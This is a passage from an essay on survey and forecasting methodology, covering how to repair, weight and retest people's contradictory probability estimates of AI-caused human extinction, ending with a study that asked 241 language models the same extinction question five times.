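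Despite these gains, averaging the panel's original estimates, contradictions included, was more accurate than repairing each person's estimates in four of the five collections. Even after repair, the average stock forecaster was less accurate than someone who answered 50% every time. The participants were judging combinations of events whose outcomes were soon known, and their original answers were often badly incoherent. We therefore can't infer from these results how much repair would improve estimates of extinction, especially from someone whose answers were already nearly coherent.

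The same researchers developed the approach for panels whose members answer only the questions they feel able to judge, in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008). That would suit AI risk, where a specialist might have a view on loss of control but none on engineered pandemics. The paper again used forecasts from real panels and reports "competitive forecasting gains" over rival methods.

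Skipped questions can distort the result. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) gives an example with three possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. Amira assigns them 30%, 60% and 10%. Benito assigns the first two 20% and 60% and skips the third, which commits him to 20% for it. Filling in that 20% and averaging gives 25%, 60% and 15%. Leaving it blank and applying the coherent approximation principle gives 26.25%, 61.25% and 12.5%, which is closer to Amira's view only because she answered one more question. An analyst can avoid this by filling in any answer that a person's other answers determine.

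### Repair or revision

The guaranteed gain from a repair is often tiny. Ruth's repair lowers her penalty of 31 by 1.8 if humanity survives, and lowers her penalty by about one part in 10,000 if AI wipes humanity out. On the log-odds scale, least squares moves her total by 0.15 and binary KL moves it by 0.29. The gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on total extinction risk was 1.8 on the same scale, so repairing contradictions of this size would do little to settle disagreements about the level of risk.

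A bigger problem is that the arithmetic can't show which answer was wrong. Ruth's total should rise to 7% if she had forgotten about pandemics, and stay at 4% if she had counted disasters started by AI twice, but least squares gives 4.6% in both cases. It changes answers she had no reason to change, so the result is a poor record of what she believes. Pettigrew avoids this problem by assuming that the probabilities are the person's real degrees of belief, measured without error, which a questionnaire can't guarantee.

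The analyst can give more weight to the answers that seem most reliable. If Ruth's total gets ten times the weight of each cause, the repaired total is 4.07%, and other weights can produce almost any total between 4% and 7%. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* describes a case where the weights have a clear basis, because each expert has observed a known number of independent trials of an event. No such trials exist for human extinction, so the weights would have to come from Ruth's own confidence in each answer or from the analyst's guess.

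Ruth might also reject the result because she doesn't believe the 0.4% figure for nuclear war. That would be reasonable, since the cut wasn't based on anything about nuclear weapons.

The alternative is to show her the contradiction and let her revise. She has information that the algorithm lacks, such as whether she forgot a cause or misread the instructions. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report gave premise probabilities that multiplied to 0.007% but a total of 5%. Asking how they read the form would probably be more useful than any compromise between the two figures.

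Revision has problems too. Ruth may just add up her probabilities for the causes without reconsidering any of them. She may be influenced by which of her two figures the tester shows first, or by a sense that the tester wants a lower number. Revision also takes time, and some people won't reply. A mechanical repair gives the same result every time and works on answers collected years ago.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* suggests that people who learn of a contradiction may want to move to the closest coherent set. No published experiment seems to have tested whether they do, or whether their own revisions are more accurate than moving their answers to that set mechanically. An experimenter could find people with contradictory forecasts on short-range questions, ask a random half to revise them, repair the other half's mechanically, and score both groups once the outcomes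 are known. Extinction forecasts can't be scored this way, so the best an experimenter could do is show people the repaired answers and record how often they accept them and what reasons they give when they don't.

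## Giving more weight to more coherent forecasters

After her answers are repaired, Ruth still has as much influence on a panel's average as anyone else. An analyst could also treat her contradiction as a reason to trust her less. Coherence weighting does this by giving more weight in the average to people who contradict themselves less.

The idea relies on the fact that true answers can't contradict each other. Suppose a tester asks for the chance that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, the chance that Buzz Aldrin was, and the chance that it was one of the two. Someone who knows the answer will say 100%, 0% and 100% without thinking about the rules of probability. Someone who is guessing might say 60%, then 30%, and half an hour later 75%, even though the first two add up to 90%. Contradictions are therefore some evidence of ignorance, even on questions whose answers the tester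 can't check.

Weighting forecasters by coherence would be useful for AI catastrophe, where nobody has a track record. Collins, Mandel and colleagues point out in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that most ways of weighting people require past results or an extra task, while coherence weighting needs only two logically related answers from each person.

### Turning contradictions into weights

Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009), in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, proposed giving larger weights to more coherent judges. The analyst first repairs each person's answers and records how far they had to move, then converts that distance into a weight and averages the repaired answers. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, use the formula

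weight = e^(−β × incoherence),

where incoherence is the square root of the summed squared changes, with probabilities written from 0 to 1. The analyst chooses β, which sets how severe the penalty is. If β is 0, everyone counts equally. In their example, somebody gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. The repair takes 5 points off each, so the incoherence is 0.10. With β = 5, this person gets 61% of the weight of a perfectly coherent one.

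Least-squares repair moved each of Ruth's five answers by 0.6 points, giving her a repaired total of 4.6% and an incoherence of 0.0134. Suppose two other invented people, Omar and Lena, join her panel. Omar gives AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes 10%, 4%, 3% and 3%, but puts the total chance of extinction at 10%. His repaired total is 12% and his incoherence is 0.0447. Lena's estimates for the four causes add up exactly to her total of 1%.

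| Weighting method | Ruth's weight | Omar's weight | Lena's weight | Panel's chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.9% |
| Formula with β = 5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1 | 5.4% |
| Formula with β = 100 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.8% |
| One divided by rank | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Relative to the least coherent person | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% |

Collins and colleagues compared the last two methods with the exponential formula. Ranking doesn't reflect how far apart people are in coherence, and the other method always gives no weight to the least coherent person, however small the mistake. Collins and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere but preferred the exponential formula, largely because it allows a mild penalty.

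The panel's estimate falls from 5.9% to as little as 1.8% without anyone changing an answer. When the outcomes of forecasts are known, an analyst can choose β by checking which value gives the most accurate averages. For extinction, the analyst would have to rely on judgment or on results from other topics.

### How much the weights add to a repair

Many comparisons combine two changes, adjusting each person's answers to make them coherent and giving more weight to more coherent people. If the result beats a simple average of the original answers, the adjustment alone may explain the gain. A fair test of weighting compares the weighted average with an equal-weight average of the same adjusted answers.

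In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) tested weighting on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people who gave roughly 30 each. Their weighted methods were significantly more accurate than making the whole panel's answers coherent without weights, and took about as long to run. They tried two measures of credibility, how incoherent a person's answers were and how far those answers were from the consensus. The second would be hard to defend for AI catastrophe, since it would penalize people for holding unusual views on a question where experts are far from agreement.

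In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues reported gains of up to 30% over a simple average, but that figure combines the effects of repairing incoherent estimates and giving more weight to more coherent forecasters. Their participants were 58 psychology undergraduates, who judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. On the moon landing, for example, the statements were that Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he wasn't, that Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty participants judged one statement from every topic before going on to a second statement from each, and so on, while the other 28 judged all four statements on a topic in a row.

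Collins and colleagues later reanalyzed these answers, repairing them before making any comparison. They drew simulated panels of up to 100 participants, 1,000 times over. Weighting alone cut the average error by up to 21.4%, with the largest panels and the most severe penalty for incoherence. Weighting helped more in the group whose related statements were far apart. In that group, weighted panels of 11 or more people beat equally weighted ones in every simulation, while the other group needed panels of at least 27.

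This fits the moon-landing explanation. A student who knows nothing about a topic can still make the numbers match when related statements appear together. Putting 59 other topics between them makes it much harder to stay consistent by remembering earlier answers, so consistency is then better evidence of whether the student knows the subject.

The 21.4% figure also depends on weighting people on each topic by their incoherence on that same topic. When Collins and colleagues instead used people's average incoherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small and inconsistent for the first group and almost disappeared for the second. A student who contradicts himself about the moon landing probably doesn't know much about it, but he may know a lot about chemistry.

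*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern. The study compared direct probabilities with probabilities derived from relative judgments, such as how many times more likely one event is than another. Its questions included forecasts and events with known distributions. Repairing incoherent judgments improved accuracy every time, while the benefit of weighting depended on how the researchers asked the questions and calculated the weights. Weighting also helped less on unrelated questions than on the questions used to set the weights.

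Mandel and colleagues found no benefit from weighting by coherence. They asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge which of four invented tribes a detained person belonged to. The analysts knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as having a job or speaking a certain language. They used the detainee's characteristics to estimate the probability of membership in each tribe. Each analyst's four estimates should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 154% among analysts who worked in their own way and 177% among those who had just been trained in a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses.

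| Treatment of the analysts' answers | Average error | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 0.23 | – |
| Each person's answers repaired | 0.15 | 35% |
| Repaired, then averaged equally over all 50 | 0.09 | 61% |

Errors are the average distance from the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives, on a scale from 0 to 1. Weighting analysts by coherence did slightly worse than weighting them equally. A simpler repair, dividing each analyst's answers by their sum, would have reduced the individual error to 0.13.

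Even the gain from repair is weak evidence of what the analysts knew. Mandel and colleagues also repaired numbers that a computer had picked at random, and the error fell from 0.33 to 0.21, a similar proportion to the drop for the analysts' answers. If four answers average 40% and must add up to 100%, almost any sensible way of shrinking them will reduce the error.

Mandel and colleagues suggest that weighting failed because the puzzle contained all the information needed to solve it, so coherence couldn't show who had more outside knowledge. I doubt this is the whole explanation, because weighting did help in another self-contained puzzle. Collins and colleagues reanalyzed four experiments in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two identical-looking turtle species on an imaginary island. Participants received some of the figures, such as how common a species was and how often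 it carried a gene, and worked out the others. Weighting cut the error by up to 38.0%.

The difference may come from what coherence required. Coherent answers to the turtle puzzle had to satisfy Bayes' theorem, so people who gave them had usually solved the problem. The analysts only needed four answers that added up to 100%, which they could give without looking at the evidence. Weights based on a different part of the turtle puzzle also worked fairly well, as one would expect if the same skill solves both parts.

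### Can coherence identify good forecasters?

Weighting by general coherence works only if coherent people tend to be more accurate on other questions too. Early studies by the psychologist George Wright and others found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that those studies had too few participants to detect one.

Later results, such as those of Ho and colleagues with their Coherence Forecasting Scale, are more encouraging. Consistency and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 among FutureSearch's AI forecasting agents, though nine agents are too few to make that figure precise.

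Coherence is one of several signs of forecasting skill, and many of them overlap. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analyzed two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that intelligence measured beforehand consistently predicted accuracy. Past accuracy is a better guide than any of these traits, according to Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*. But a record of past accuracy takes time to collect, and for forecasts of extinction it can come only from questions about other events.

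FRI addresses the time problem with a one-hour exam that Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. Scores on it explain 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide range of events (a correlation of about 0.87). The top-scoring fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a cutoff there would have excluded the other third.

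The exam tests more than coherence. It measures whether people properly use base rates, meaning how common something is in general, and whether they revise probabilities correctly when they get new evidence. Both skills predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence. The exam also includes real forecasting questions, for which people give five increasing values that describe their beliefs about an uncertain quantity (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*). Because the values must increase, one kind of contradiction is impossible, and people can't earn credit for avoiding it.

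Another substitute for a track record is asking people to predict each other's forecasts. For existential risk, Karger and colleagues proposed having people predict the forecasts of top forecasters. According to the newsletter post *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, such methods evaluate forecasters almost as well as scoring them against real outcomes. These methods can reward people for understanding what good forecasters think, but if those forecasters share a blind spot about AI, people with the same blind spot will score best.

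### Weighting estimates of AI catastrophe

None of these experiments weighted anyone's estimate of AI catastrophe. They used questions whose answers researchers could check, and most of these questions were not about events with a chance of 1% or less. The correct probabilities in the tribe puzzle, for example, ranged from 8% to 46%.

The formula itself has a problem with small probabilities because it measures incoherence in percentage points. Suppose Ruth's brother gives answers exactly one-tenth the size of hers: 0.3%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.1% for the causes, and 0.4% for the total. His causes add up to 1.75 times his total, just as hers do, but his incoherence in percentage points is a tenth of hers. With β = 100, he gets a weight of 0.87 and she gets 0.26. If low and high estimators contradicted themselves equally in proportional terms, the formula would still give the low ones more weight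 and pull the panel's estimate down.

Part of the fall from 5.9% to 1.8% in the panel above comes from measuring incoherence in points. Omar's incoherence is 3.3 times Ruth's in points, but in log-odds the gap between his causes and his total is only 1.4 times hers. An analyst who wants to weight extinction estimates should therefore measure incoherence in log-odds, and would need to choose a new β for that scale.

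People who answer 0% to everything are a harder case because their answers are coherent. Their estimates for each cause add up to their total, their estimates for shorter periods are no higher than for longer ones, and they rate extinction as no more likely than catastrophe. If one such person joins Ruth, Omar and Lena, the panel's estimate with β = 100 drops from 1.8% to 1.0%. Zero was a common answer in the 2018 survey of Americans, so people who may only have meant "very unlikely" could dominate a weighted average of the public's answers. Switching to log-odds wouldn't help with zeros. Also asking for the chance of survival would catch people who type 0 in every box, but not those who answer 100% to that question.

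Collins and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in the turtle experiments. Four people answered 50% to everything, which was coherent but badly wrong. With the most severe penalty, increasing the panel from 25 to 100 people could make it less accurate, because a larger panel was more likely to include one of the four, who then received heavy weight. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they stopped counting whether a statement and its negation added up to 100%, since anyone who answers 50% to both passes that check. Checks with four exclusive possibilities are better at catching these people, because four answers of 50% add up to 200%. The formula with β = 5 would cut such a person's weight to 8%.

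No similar adjustment can fully separate sincere answers of zero from those given to save effort. Someone who has thought hard about AI and concluded that extinction is practically impossible will give the same answers as someone who just wanted to finish the survey. The tester could ask for reasons or use the 1-in-X format, although that may change the answers too.

In the moon-landing example, some people are consistent because they know the answer, but nobody knows in that sense whether AI will cause extinction. A researcher with a detailed picture of how AI development might go wrong could give consistent answers because they all come from that picture, but the picture could be mistaken. Collins and colleagues warn about such false experts, whose confidence makes them coherent even though they are wrong.

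Numerical skill is a more ordinary explanation. Himmelstein and colleagues' result on intelligence and the weaker coherence of less numerate people in Sinayev and Peters' survey suggest that coherence weights would partly measure how comfortable someone is with probabilities. A machine-learning researcher who knows training methods well but rarely uses percentages could lose influence to an actuary who has never read about AI. The weights should improve the average if experts and superforecasters disagree mainly because the experts handle small probabilities badly, but could make it worse if they disagree because superforecasters underestimate what AI systems will be able to do.

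An analyst could partly test this with the XPT's public answers by scoring each participant's incoherence on the extinction and catastrophe questions, then checking whether the more coherent participants were also more accurate on the short-range questions that have since resolved. It would help to include measures of numerical skill and knowledge of AI, to see whether coherence predicts anything that they don't. However, many of the rules linking the XPT's questions only set upper limits, so anyone whose total is high enough to cover every cause will pass, and the scores may not separate people very well. Even if coherent participants proved to be better short-range forecasters, that wouldn't establish that they are right about 2100.

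Announcing the weights in advance would weaken them further, because participants could start with the total they want and work backwards. Someone who wants the panel to report a 40% risk, or a 0.01% risk, can divide that total among the causes, check the dates and get full weight. People can also give consistent answers without any wish to manipulate the result. Many of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument probably got their totals by multiplying their probabilities for its premises, which would have given them high weights regardless of what they knew about AI.

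Testers can make this harder by scattering the linked questions among unrelated ones and by writing new questions for each round. Collins and colleagues also suggest asking people the same questions more than once, because someone who knows a subject should give more similar answers each time than someone who was coherent by accident. However, someone who always answers 0% would still pass.

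## Asking the same question again

Three weeks after filling in her questionnaire, Ruth answers it again and puts the total chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% instead of 4%. She may have learned something in between, or she may have no exact figure in mind and say 4% on some days and 6% on others. A retest shows how much day-to-day variation to expect. The tester asks the same people the same question twice, does nothing in between to change their minds, and measures how far their answers move.

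Like a coherence test, asking the same question again doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) compares judgments to shots at a target. If the target were erased, you could still see how widely the shots had scattered, though not whether they had landed in the right place.

### Running a retest

The second round has to repeat the first round's wording, response format, question order and any examples. College graduates surveyed by FRI gave answers hundreds of thousands of times lower in a new format, so even a small improvement to a question could change the answers by more than the variation the tester wants to measure.

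Respondents shouldn't see their earlier answers, and it helps if they don't expect a second round, because people who expect one may memorize their figures. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009), students gave their first estimates without knowing they would have to estimate again. Placing unrelated questions around the important ones also helps, as it does in a coherence test.

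After the second round, the tester asks what each person has read, watched or discussed about AI since the first round, and then what they remember answering. Asking earlier would remind people of their old figures. The tester should also ask the first question before revealing any change in a person's estimates, or the person may invent a reason for the change.

A researcher who wants to know whether an argument changes minds needs a control group. A randomly chosen half of the respondents read the argument, the other half read something unrelated, and everyone answers twice. If 35% of the first group and 30% of the control group change their answers, the argument probably accounts for only a few of the changes. Surveys taken before and after an event, such as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), serve a different purpose from a plain retest because the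 event could change people's minds.

More rounds give a better measurement, but people get bored. In an experiment described in *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), 110 people repeatedly rated 220 photographs of landmarks in European capitals. The set contained several similar pictures of each landmark, to make individual ratings harder to remember. After about four rounds, people seemed to start answering at random.

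### From two rounds to one figure

Suppose that each answer, on the log-odds scale, is a person's steady view plus a random error, and that the errors have a standard deviation of σ. Subtracting the first answer from the second removes the steady view and leaves the difference between two errors. The variances of independent errors add up, so this difference has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Therefore

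occasion noise = standard deviation of the differences / √2.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.41, the noise is 1.0. That is large enough that someone with a steady view of 5% would answer below 1.9% or above 12.5% about a third of the time.

Here is the calculation for Ruth's panel, with two more invented members:

| Respondent | First answer | Second answer | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
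| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 4% | 6% | +2 | +0.43 |
| Omar | 10% | 5% | −5 | −0.75 |
| Lena | 1% | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.70 |
| Tom | 20% | 30% | +10 | +0.54 |
| Mei | 0.5% | 2% | +1.5 | +1.40 |

The changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.91, so the panel's occasion noise is 0.64. Mei contributes the most to it, although her answer moved by only 1.5 percentage points. Five people are far too few for a real study. If the errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of occasion noise from 50 people will typically be off by about 10%, and one from 200 people by about 5%.

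The average change was +0.18. The formula separates this shift in the average from random variation within individuals, as Hopkins does in *Measures of Reliability in Sports Medicine and Science*. If alarming news had raised everyone's log-odds by another 0.5, the average change would have been +0.68, but the estimate of noise would still be 0.64.

Rounding can exaggerate or hide changes in a person's estimate. Someone who wavers between 1.4% and 1.6% but answers in whole numbers will switch between 1% and 2%, a change of 0.70 in log-odds. People who always round to the nearest 10% may give the same answer twice even though their estimate has changed slightly. The tester has to count answers of 0% separately, since their log-odds are infinite.

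Researchers often report test-retest reliability instead, which is the correlation between the group's first and second answers. This depends on how much people disagree as well as on how much each person wavers. Suppose two groups both have noise of 1.0. The correlation will be about 0.80 in a group whose steady views have a standard deviation of 2.0, but about 0.20 in a group where the standard deviation is 0.5. Estimates of extinction range so widely that a group could have a high correlation even if everyone in it wavered a great deal. The correlation is still worth reporting because it limits how strongly the estimates can correlate with anything else.

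### Ten minutes or two years

If Ruth answers again after ten minutes, she will probably remember saying 4% and repeat it, so the tester will have measured her memory. Waiting longer helps, as a guessing game at a Dutch casino chain illustrates. In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors guessed how many objects were in a large container shaped like a champagne glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) compared the first two guesses of about 60,000 players in each year in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. The correlation was above 0.8 when players entered both guesses at once, but about 0.5 when they waited several weeks between guesses.

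The casino revealed nothing about the contents between guesses, so official news didn't cause the drop. Forgetting is a likely cause, but players could also talk to each other and chose when to guess again. Those who came back weeks later may have been less sure of their answers from the start.

Over a long interval, people may have good reasons to change their answers. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses a survey that asked Americans in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. In the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, the two answers had a correlation of 0.47. The 2008 financial crisis came between the two rounds, and if someone became more cautious after losing half their savings, the change in their answer was not random noise.

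Retesting random groups after different intervals can help separate noise from real changes of mind. If people have forgotten their first answers by the fourth week, noise should add the same amount to the variance of the differences after four weeks as after eight, while real changes should keep accumulating. Suppose the variance is 1.0 after four weeks and 1.2 after eight. The extra 0.2 is then the estimated effect of four weeks of real changes. Subtracting it from the four-week variance leaves 0.8, so the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of √(0.8/2), or 0.63. Using the eight-week variance without this correction would give 0.77. The method assumes that news arrives at a steady rate, which is optimistic for AI, so the record of what people read still matters.

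### Other kinds of noise

*Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, distinguishes occasion noise from two other kinds, using the example of judges who sentence the same criminals. Some judges are harsher than others on average, which the book calls level noise. Judges also differ in which cases they treat harshly, so a generally strict judge may be lenient with a certain kind of defendant. This is pattern noise, and in many settings it is the largest of the three. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's sentences for the same case, caused by tiredness or a bad mood, for example.

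Level noise would make one forecaster's existential risk estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war all higher than another's. Pattern noise would make two forecasters rank those risks differently. Only occasion noise would make the same forecaster estimate the risk from AI at 3% on Monday and 5% on Thursday.

The word "noise" fits disagreement between judges better than disagreement between AI forecasters. A defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case, but two forecasters may disagree because they have read different things or have good reasons to weigh the same evidence differently. A retest measures only the variation within each person, which is harder to justify.

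People quoting results can easily confuse disagreement between people with inconsistency in one person's answers. Kahneman and colleagues asked professionals at two financial firms to put a dollar value on identical cases. Executives had expected the values to differ by 5% to 10%, but two randomly chosen employees differed by 48% on average at one firm and 60% at the other. Each employee judged a case only once, so these figures don't measure how much any one employee's answer would have changed on another day.

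### How much professionals change their answers

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases twice, in realistic versions of their everyday work. Most of this research came from medicine, psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management and business. Reliability differed between fields, and between studies that repeated cases within a single session and studies that repeated the task days or months later. The studies varied so much in quality and method that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

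Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their figures differed by 71% on average. Pathologists who assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice gave ratings that correlated at 0.61. Both groups had training, relevant experience and a specific case to judge. Someone estimating the chance of extinction by AI has no such case, so their answers are unlikely to be much steadier unless they have memorized a figure.

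Ordinary survey answers vary too. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) includes a retest of 200 people after two weeks. They gave the same answer to 80% of the questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and behavior, but to only 58% of the questions on a personality test. Yet their overall personality scores correlated at 0.88, because each score combines many questions, and the errors on those questions partly cancel. A p(doom) is the answer to a single question, so its errors can't cancel in this way.

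*Same Person, Different Advice* also reports a separate retest in Berlin, in which people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. A third of them changed their rating by at least two points, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.54.

Probability judgments show the same tendency. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes research in which people judged the same events repeatedly and gave different answers without new information. Their answers varied more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. That variation is in percentage points, so small probabilities aren't necessarily steadier in log-odds.

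### Averaging two guesses

If part of each answer is random error, the average of two answers should be more accurate than one. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 by asking people general-knowledge questions and then asking them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, particularly when the guesses were three weeks apart. Steegen et al. (2014) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance but did not find an extra benefit from waiting.

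Waiting seems to help in the casino data. Averaging two guesses entered at the same time reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%, compared with about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. But even averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been only about as accurate as averaging one and a half people's guesses. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that lasting differences between players' errors had about twice the variance of the random errors within each player. Averaging can remove the random errors, but if a player misjudged the size of the container, every guess will probably share that mistake.

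Herzog and Hertwig tried to make the second guess less similar to the first. They had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. Half simply guessed again the second time. The others looked at their first answers, assumed they were wrong, thought of reasons why, and then gave another estimate. Averaging a student's two guesses reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points in the first group and 4.1 in the second. Averaging a student's guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1.

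Nobody can check whether averaging brings an AI catastrophe estimate closer to the truth, but it should at least make the estimate steadier. Ruth's answers of 4% and 6% average to 4.9% on the log-odds scale, and random errors make the average of two answers vary only about 71% as much as a single answer. If she misunderstands how AI systems work, that mistake will affect both answers, and averaging won't remove it.

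Noise can still account for much of the difference between good and bad forecasters. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analyzed four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Its model divides the causes of error into three. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, information is how well forecasts track what eventually happens, and noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

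The tournament organizers tried to improve accuracy by training forecasters in probability, putting them in teams, and picking out the best as superforecasters. They hadn't designed any of these methods to reduce noise, but according to INSEAD's (2023) slides on the model, training worked almost entirely by reducing it, while the other two methods improved all three components.

This makes it plausible that some training in probability would also steady people's estimates of AI risk. However, noise in this model includes irrelevant differences between forecasters as well as variation within each one, while a retest measures only the variation within each one. Researchers also need to know which events happened to divide up the error this way, so they can't apply the model to forecasts of extinction.

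### Contradictions caused by noise

Random errors can also make a coherent person look incoherent. Suppose someone's steady estimates are a 4% chance of existential catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, and each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. They will give extinction the higher probability about a third of the time. If their steady estimate for extinction is 1%, this will happen only about 2% of the time. Reversals should therefore be most common when two nested events have similar probabilities. They would be rarer if a gloomy mood raised both answers together.

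Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that noise explains several well-known errors in probability judgment. In their model, a person judges how likely an event is by counting how many remembered episodes contain it. The person has a small chance d of misreading each episode, either by missing the event or by seeing it where it didn't occur. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

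P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

When P is close to zero, there are far more opportunities to see the event by mistake than to miss it, so errors raise the estimate. With d = 1%, a true proportion of 0.1% produces an average estimate of about 1.1%. Errors lower the estimate when P is close to 100%, and cancel out on average when P is 50%. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu had already argued in 1994 that random error could make people's probabilities look too moderate.

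The upward push also makes the average estimates for n separate causes add up to more than the average estimate for the total, by (n − 1)d. Ruth's four causes exceeded her total by 3 points, which is what the model predicts if d is 1%. Her original answers of 3%, 2%, 1% and 1%, with a total of 4%, match the average answers of a person with coherent underlying beliefs of 2.04%, 1.02%, 0% and 0%, with a total of 3.06%. The repairs in the earlier example raised her total to between 4.6% and 5.3%, so if this kind of noise caused the contradiction, they moved her total further from her underlying belief.

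Support theory explains the same excess by the evidence that a list of causes brings to mind. A retest alone wouldn't settle which explanation is right, since both predict that Ruth's causes will exceed her total again. Costello and Watts suggest a better test. For any two events A and B, their model predicts that the errors in

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

cancel on average, leaving zero, as the rules of probability require. In two experiments, people's answers came very close to this even though their individual estimates were biased. Someone who relied on rules of thumb instead of the rules of probability would have no obvious reason to make errors that cancel so neatly.

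One weakness of the model is that nobody has episodes of human extinction to remember, although Costello and Watts stress that faulty recall is only one possible source of noise. In its simplest form, the model also predicts that repeated estimates will vary by the same amount whatever the probability, which conflicts with the finding that they vary most near 50%. It also can't easily explain how often people rate "A and B" as likelier than A. It predicts that they will do so at most half the time, but in some early experiments more than 80% did. Costello and Watts attribute the excess to flaws in those experiments and point to later ones with rates between 10% and 50%.

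Reversals are easier for a tester to interpret than sums. If Ruth gives extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe in one round but not in the next, noise is a good explanation. If she does so in every round, she has probably misunderstood one of the questions or holds contradictory beliefs.

### No plain retest of AI catastrophe estimates

Nobody seems to have published a study that asks people for their probability of AI catastrophe, then asks them again later without any intervention in between. FRI's college graduates answered twice, but in different formats. The AI Impacts surveys have repeated questions, but their published results compare the groups that responded each time, which doesn't show how much any individual's answer changed.

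The closest thing to a retest is probably an online experiment described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, in which people gave a probability of doom before and after reading an argument. In the largest round, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The arguments were supposed to raise people's estimates, but a weak argument can reasonably make someone less worried, so the decreases aren't necessarily noise. Many of the 65% may have remembered their first answers.

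The experiment shows that the response format affects how much people appear to waver. Participants who answered with a slider shifted their answers more, both up and down, than those who chose from a set of buttons. It is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place, while a button that covers a range of probabilities hides small changes. A retest should therefore let people type a number, and report how many changed their answers and by how much.

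A proper study would not be difficult. A few hundred people could answer a short set of questions about AI catastrophe and a few about ordinary events, then answer them all again three or four weeks later. Comparing the two sets would show whether people's estimates of AI risk change more than their other estimates do. Public figures who have repeated the same p(doom) for years would be poor participants, because they would still remember it after any practical interval.

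### Asking 241 language models five times

It is much easier to measure how answers vary when a question is repeated in language models than in people. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, in the version without a time limit. On 6 November 2026, Kauk sent it five times to each of 241 models, at every level of reasoning they offered. The calls cost about $35 in total.

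Averaged over the five runs, the models' answers had a median of 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%.

The reliability of a single run was 0.54, meaning that lasting differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variance in single answers and variation between runs accounted for the rest. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85. When asked for the most likely cause, the model gave the same answer in every run for 72% of the combinations of model and setting.

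The models' reliability of 0.54 is low partly because their estimates are so close to each other. Based on the reported figures, a model's estimate typically varies by roughly 4 percentage points between runs. The same variation would have given the AI researchers a reliability of about 0.97, because their estimates differ far more from one person to the next.

This design avoids the main problems of retesting people. A model's earlier answer doesn't carry over to the next run, and no news reaches it between runs. The runs weren't quite identical, though, because Kauk randomized the order of the four possible causes, and different companies' servers sometimes ran the same model.

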